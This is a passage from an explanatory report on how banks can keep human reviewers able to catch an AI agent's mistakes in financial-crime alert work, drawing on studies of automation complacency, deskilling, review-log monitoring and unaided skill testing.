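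People can work hard on a review without checking the point that matters. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden error but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that passing did not guarantee correct code.

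The researchers logged prompts, tests, keystrokes and cursor movements. They tracked participants' gaze with smart glasses and measured heart activity and breathing with a watch. After each task, participants rated their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work.

Participants fixed the hidden error in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 65 tasks, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, so a manager who counted checks would have been satisfied with nearly everyone. But the checks exposed the error in only about half of the tasks, and in five of those the participant did not recognise it. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

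After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their code had done. In the second half they fixed 51 percent of the hidden errors, up from 28 percent, but did extra checks no more often. They seem to have chosen better checks and understood the results more fully, though practice may have helped too. A log that recorded only the number of checks would not have shown the improvement.

Several of the researchers' other measures were poor guides to who had caught the error:

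| Measure | When participants fixed the error | When they missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Typing and cursor speed | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gaze | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Heart activity and breathing | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

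The difference in time probably overstates how much longer the successful participants spent looking, because they also had to repair the code. Confidence was no better than gaze as a guide to whether participants had caught the error. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Their thoroughness ratings were somewhat more useful, but only when the researchers compared each rating with the same person's other ratings.

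Participants also fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. A bank could check its own logs for the same pattern by comparing how many records reviewers open just after they catch an error with how many they open a few alerts later.

### One log worked by hand

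Suppose the café's file contains six documents. To set a minimum reading time, the bank assumes that nobody can read more than 400 words a minute or take in more than two lines of a statement a second.

| Document | Length | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|
| Alert notice | 80 words | 12 seconds |
| Agent's narrative | 400 words | 60 seconds |
| This July's statement | 60 lines | 30 seconds |
| Last July's statement | 60 lines | 30 seconds |
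| Customer's file | 200 words | 30 seconds |
| Earlier alerts | 120 words | 18 seconds |
| Total | | 3 minutes |

This is much less than the eight minutes allowed earlier for a proper review, because it leaves out comparing the figures, searching for other accounts and recording the outcome. Three reviewers each close the alert, and the system logs the following:

| Reviewer | What the log contains | Total time |
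|---|---|---|
| Ana | Opens the narrative, then signs | 9 seconds |
| Ben | Opens all six documents in the order listed, each for slightly longer than its minimum, then signs | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
| Chloe | Opens this July's statement, then last July's, returns to this July's, searches for the owner's other accounts, then signs | 2 minutes 20 seconds |

Ana cannot have read even the narrative in nine seconds. Unless she had worked on the alert before, or the log is incomplete, she rubber-stamped the closure. Closing the alert could still have been the right decision.

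Ben had time to read everything, but he could have spent it looking at his phone. His log shows that he never searched for a second account. If the bank requires that search, he skipped a step, however carefully he read the rest.

Chloe took less than the three-minute minimum, so a rule based on total time would flag her and pass Ben. Yet her log looks more like a real check than his does. She went back to the first statement after opening the second, as someone comparing the figures would, and she searched outside the file. But she never opened the customer's file, which her supervisor might want to ask about.

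Even Chloe's log does not show that she judged the case well. If her search had found a second account with similar deposits and she had closed the alert anyway, the log might look the same. The bank could also record the search results, but it would still not know whether she understood them.

### False alarms and gaming

Chloe's case suggests setting minimum review times for the records that matter most for each type of alert, rather than for the whole file. Some quick reviews will still be sound, since an experienced reviewer may need only a few seconds to see that a large deposit came from the sale of a pensioner's house.

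Suppose that two of the ten reviewers sign half of their recommended closures unread, in under 30 seconds each. The other eight also finish a tenth of theirs that fast, but only because the alerts are obvious. If each reviewer signs 90 closures a day, a rule that flags every closure under 30 seconds catches 90 unread ones and 72 sound ones daily. A manager who reprimanded someone for each flag would be wrong 44 percent of the time. Counting quick closures by reviewer separates the two groups much more clearly, since each careless reviewer has 45 a day and each of the others has nine.

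The bank should still check why a reviewer is fast before drawing conclusions. It can re-review 20 of the person's quick closures, or look at how many seeded cases they have caught over several months. If a fast reviewer catches as many as slower colleagues, the speed probably comes from skill.

Reviewers who know the rule can easily get around it by leaving a page open while they do something else, or by clicking through every document without reading. The bank could respond by tracking the mouse and treating a still cursor as idleness, but this could penalise the wrong people. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the participants who caught errors spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Having to keep the mouse moving would also distract reviewers from the evidence.

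The traces are most informative when reviewers have nothing to gain by faking them. The bank can preserve some of their value by using them to choose files for re-review, but not to set pay or appraise reviewers.

### The cost to the people watched

Time records can also create the pressure they are supposed to detect. Rucker and Armstrong report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that Cigna tracked every minute its staff doctors spent deciding whether to pay for care. Debby Day, a former medical director there, said her bosses cared more about speed than being right. According to the trade publication Managed Healthcare Executive, Day alleges that speed increasingly influenced raises and bonuses. Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors, but the spreadsheets ProPublica described listed doctors by name.

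A reviewer who knows a manager can see every pause may avoid asking a colleague for advice or taking time over a strange case. Constant monitoring can also be stressful and humiliating, particularly for experienced staff whose work nobody has reason to doubt. A bank should count that as a harm even if the logs help it catch errors.

A bank can make monitoring less intrusive by collecting less data. The log of documents, searches and times already identifies reviewers like Ana, and the programming experiment gives the bank no good reason to add eye trackers or heart monitors. Reviewers should know what the system records, be able to see their own logs, and have a chance to explain a flagged review before anyone acts on it. Ana, for example, may have read the whole file the previous afternoon and come back only to sign.

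## Keeping investigators able to disagree

A reviewer can open every record in the café's file and still wrongly close the alert because they don't understand them. Someone who has investigated a few hundred small businesses knows that card payments usually rise along with cash in a busy month, and that an owner avoiding reports may use several branches or a second account. The agent's file may not mention any of this, so a reviewer who doesn't already know it has little basis for disagreeing.

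People learn much of this from harmless alerts. On the hypothetical team's figures, an analyst who works from the evidence alone spends 12 minutes on each alert and handles about 8,750 a year. About 350 deserve escalation, and the analyst learns what ordinary customers look like from the other 8,400. An agent takes over this routine work and leaves reviewers to catch its mistakes, which is harder and gives them less practice.

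### Bainbridge's argument

The same problem arose in factories and cockpits long before banks had AI agents. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may lose the ability to do the work after years of only watching. Yet operators tend to have to take over when something unusual is happening, which requires more skill than normal.

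Classroom training can't easily make up for this. Bainbridge argued that people develop such knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works, and that they understand and remember little of what they learn without practice. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand, but later generations would not have. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because people rarely have to step in.

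The paper supports its argument with earlier research rather than a new experiment, and parts of it apply poorly to banks. A plant operator may have seconds to react, while a reviewer can usually take a few more minutes. But an operator often has an alarm to signal that something is wrong, whereas a reviewer who receives a wrong closure sees a tidy file with no such warning.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

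*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes something similar at an accounting firm in northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. Its accountants had to track how much value clients' buildings, machines and other assets lost each year. The country's tax and accounting rules treat this loss differently, so someone also had to track the gap between the two figures.

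In 2008, the firm began using a program that did nearly all of this and produced finished tax reports. The program was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking reports for which they were legally responsible. It could explain its calculations, but they rarely read the explanations. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," one of them told the researchers. The firm made one accountant responsible for keeping the others' knowledge up to date, but it didn't test what they knew or require them to attend outside training.

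In 2015, managers decided to replace the program with a general accounting system that lacked these functions. The accountant responsible for everyone's knowledge left soon afterwards. Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match, because nobody had recorded the differences that the program used to handle. The firm had to call in consultants from the program's supplier.

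The accountants relearned the work by studying tax rules, working backwards from the program's old calculations and solving example cases together. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

The researchers interviewed 16 people, most of them at the firm, but nobody had measured the accountants' skills before or after. They studied the firm in depth because the problem had already come to light, so the case can't show how common such losses are. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. That view is defensible, because the program saved the firm a great deal of work for seven years.

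The firm learned about its mistakes because clients and the tax agency complained. A bank whose reviewers lost their skills would get no complaints about cases it wrongly closed. It would also need those skills while the agent was still running, to catch the agent's mistakes.

### Doctors after AI arrived

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared about three months before the change with about three months after it.

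| | Without AI, before its introduction | Without AI, after its introduction | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which doctors found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, doctors working without it found adenomas in six percentage points fewer patients. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas per patient.

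But other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, points out that tiredness or lack of time could have lowered detection. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, and that nobody recorded how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths.

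The last column of the table shows that even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had unaided a few months earlier, which is another reason for caution. The difference was not significant after adjustment, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain why both later figures were lower.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, which would be a loss of effort rather than ability. They also consider it unlikely that the skills of such experienced doctors would change much in a few months. They use this argument to rule out other causes, but it also counts against rapid deskilling. The distinction affects how a bank should respond, because a reviewer who has forgotten how to investigate needs practice, while one who has stopped trying may need more time or a reason to care.

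A longer Japanese study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 patients, who were examined by 53 doctors according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Doctors who had higher detection rates before the AI arrived kept improving, even when they worked without it. Those with lower rates neither improved nor got worse.

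This study was not randomised either. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers say that studies of deskilling differ too much in length, participants and methods to support a definite conclusion. Doctors in both countries did about half of their examinations without AI. If the Polish decline was real, that much unaided work did not prevent it, and a bank would give its reviewers far less.

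### Losing a skill and never learning it

At the accounting firm, one accountant with 15 years' experience was unsure how to do the task once the program was gone, and needed a refresher. Two others had joined at about the time the program arrived. They knew the standard cases but had never mastered the difficult ones, because the program handled those too. They had to learn parts of the job for the first time.

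The second problem may be harder to notice, because no individual reviewer gets worse. Suppose two of the hypothetical team's ten reviewers leave each year, regardless of experience, and the bank replaces them with people who have only worked with the agent. After three years, about half of the team would never have investigated an alert without it. If experienced reviewers catch 45 percent of wrong closures and newcomers catch 20 percent, the team's catch rate would fall from 45 to about 33 percent. The bank can spot this by reporting results separately for reviewers who joined before it introduced the agent and those who joined after.

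The shortage could then spread to Level 2 if the bank fills it by promoting reviewers. Bainbridge made the related point that supervisors can't take over from a struggling operator unless they have kept in practice. Level 2 investigators who use an agent for their own cases also need to work some cases without it, particularly if they settle disagreements between reviewers and the agent.

None of these studies followed financial crime investigators, and the colonoscopy studies measured how well people see, not how well they judge a customer's explanation. A bank can't use them to predict how quickly its reviewers would lose their skills, but it can have reviewers keep doing some work without AI and measure whether their skills change.

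### Ten unaided cases a day

Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers on the Polish study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling yet. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator if that wasn't possible. Banks can do both fairly easily, because misjudging one alert doesn't halt operations the way an operator's mistake can at a plant.

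A bank that uses blind-first review on a random tenth of its alerts already gives its reviewers the equivalent of time at the controls. The hypothetical team would receive 100 such alerts a day, or ten for each of its ten reviewers. At 12 minutes each, those ten would take two hours of a reviewer's seven-hour day. If the bank hires the two extra reviewers this requires, each reviewer's share falls to about eight. If it doesn't, reviewers will have to spend less time on their other 90 alerts.

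The bank can use past cases with known answers as a simulator. The table compares a year of each kind of practice for one reviewer, assuming half of the past cases deserve escalation.

| Arrangement | Unaided cases a year | Cases that deserve escalation | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts from the evidence, as before the agent | 8,750 | 350 | 1,750 |
| Ten blind-first alerts a day | 2,500 | 100 | 500 |
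| Five past cases a week | 250 | 125 | 50 |
| Agent's files only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An hour of past cases a week therefore gives a reviewer slightly more experience of suspicious customers than two hours of blind-first review a day, and would cost the team of ten about $29,000 a year in working time. But reviewers who practised only on past cases would see too few ordinary customers and might start to suspect everyone. Blind-first review also gets live alerts done and measures the agent's influence, so the bank gets more than practice from the 500 hours spent on it.

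Past cases also go out of date because criminals change their methods. Bainbridge faced a similar problem with simulators, which can't reproduce unknown faults, and recommended teaching general strategies rather than set responses. For the café, a general strategy would be to ask where else the owner could have put the money. A reviewer who learned only to look for deposits just under $10,000 would have nothing to look for once launderers stopped making them.

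### Teaching newcomers

A newcomer needs more than ten unaided cases a day. The bank could have each new reviewer work entirely from the evidence for the first six months. At 35 alerts a day, they would investigate about 4,400 alerts, of which about 175 would deserve escalation. Other reviewers each handle 100 alerts a day, so the lost output would cost about $32,500 per newcomer, and somewhat more because beginners are slow. On a team with a target of 50 alerts a day, it would cost about $15,000. The bank should exclude these alerts when it compares blind-first with ordinary review, or it will confuse the effect of the verdict with the effect of inexperience.

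After recording an outcome, the newcomer could read the agent's file and compare the two. The agent is right about most alerts, so the newcomer could learn from it how to handle ordinary ones, but could also pick up its blind spots. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) cites experiments in which people kept repeating an AI's biases in later judgments they made without it. A newcomer who learned from an agent that never looks for second accounts might not look for them either.

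Pairing newcomers with experienced investigators gives the newcomers another source of answers. Each week, a newcomer could join a Level 2 investigator on one case and say what they would check next before the investigator does. If this adds an hour to each case, it would take 26 hours of the investigator's time over six months. Some cases should involve customers who turn out to be innocent, because newcomers also need to learn when to stop looking.

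Reviewers at every level need to know how their escalations ended. They learn little from "no further action" alone. A useful note would name the record that settled the matter, such as an invoice for a catering job that explained a café's extra cash. Banks must keep suspicious activity reports confidential, so the note may have to describe the evidence without revealing whether the bank filed one.

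Level 2 can report back only on escalated alerts, so the bank should also tell reviewers about the wrong closures found in re-reviews, even though there will be only a few each month.

### Testing reviewers without the agent

Di Santi and Florida propose testing people at intervals with the AI switched off and calculating how fast their performance changes:

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

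Suppose each of the ten reviewers judges 40 past cases in January and another 40 in July, and half of the cases in each test deserve escalation. The team recognises 140 of the 200 suspicious cases in January and 120 in July. Its score has fallen from 70 to 60 percent in half a year, a drift of minus 20 points a year. If the reviewers get different cases, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3 or 4 percent of the time.

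The bank can split the cases into two sets at random and start half of the team on each, so that one test isn't harder than the other. It should also count how many harmless customers the reviewers escalate. Two tests a year would take each reviewer 16 hours and cost the team about $9,000.

As with seeded cases, the results are too imprecise to judge one person. Reviewers also know that they are being tested, which they don't with seeded cases. They may try harder than usual, so the bank would learn how well they can review cases rather than how well they usually do.

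Investigators' unaided skill also has to influence the final decision. Di Santi and Florida tested their measures in a computer simulation with no human participants. Even with skill loss set to zero, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone until the researchers added a way for human skill to contribute to the joint result. Because they built this effect into the model, the simulation is not evidence about real teams. Still, a bank could easily maintain its investigators' skill and leave it unused by paying for training and then giving reviewers a minute to sign each file.

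### Checking an agent as a skill of its own

In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) say they think the word "deskilling" is misleading and call the change skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor using AI might spend less time watching for every small growth and more time making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

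The same is true of much alert work. A reviewer no longer needs to remember which system holds last year's statements if the agent fetches them reliably, and few people would miss typing up the narrative. Trying to preserve every old skill would take time away from more useful training.

Checking an agent also takes knowledge that older investigators may not have. Reviewers need to know which records the agent searches, which kinds of customer it tends to misjudge, and which check would expose a mistake fastest. People can probably learn this. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants fixed more of the AI's hidden errors after they saw how their first tasks turned out. A bank could build a short course from cases it has already found were wrongly closed, and ask reviewers to name the one record that would have exposed each mistake.

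Such a course can't replace investigative skill. A reviewer who learns that the agent often overlooks second accounts may search for one and find it, but still has to decide whether its deposits are suspicious. What reviewers know about the agent's usual errors may also go out of date with its next update.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend maintaining both abilities and measuring performance with and without AI separately. Comparing the results can help the bank decide what to teach. Suppose reviewers recognise 70 percent of suspicious cases unaided but only 45 percent of equally hard cases when the agent recommends closing them. They can investigate well enough, so the bank should look at how much time they have and how they use the agent's file. If they recognise only 50 percent unaided, hiding the agent's recommendation would raise their detection rate by at most a few percentage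 points, and they mainly need more practice with the evidence.
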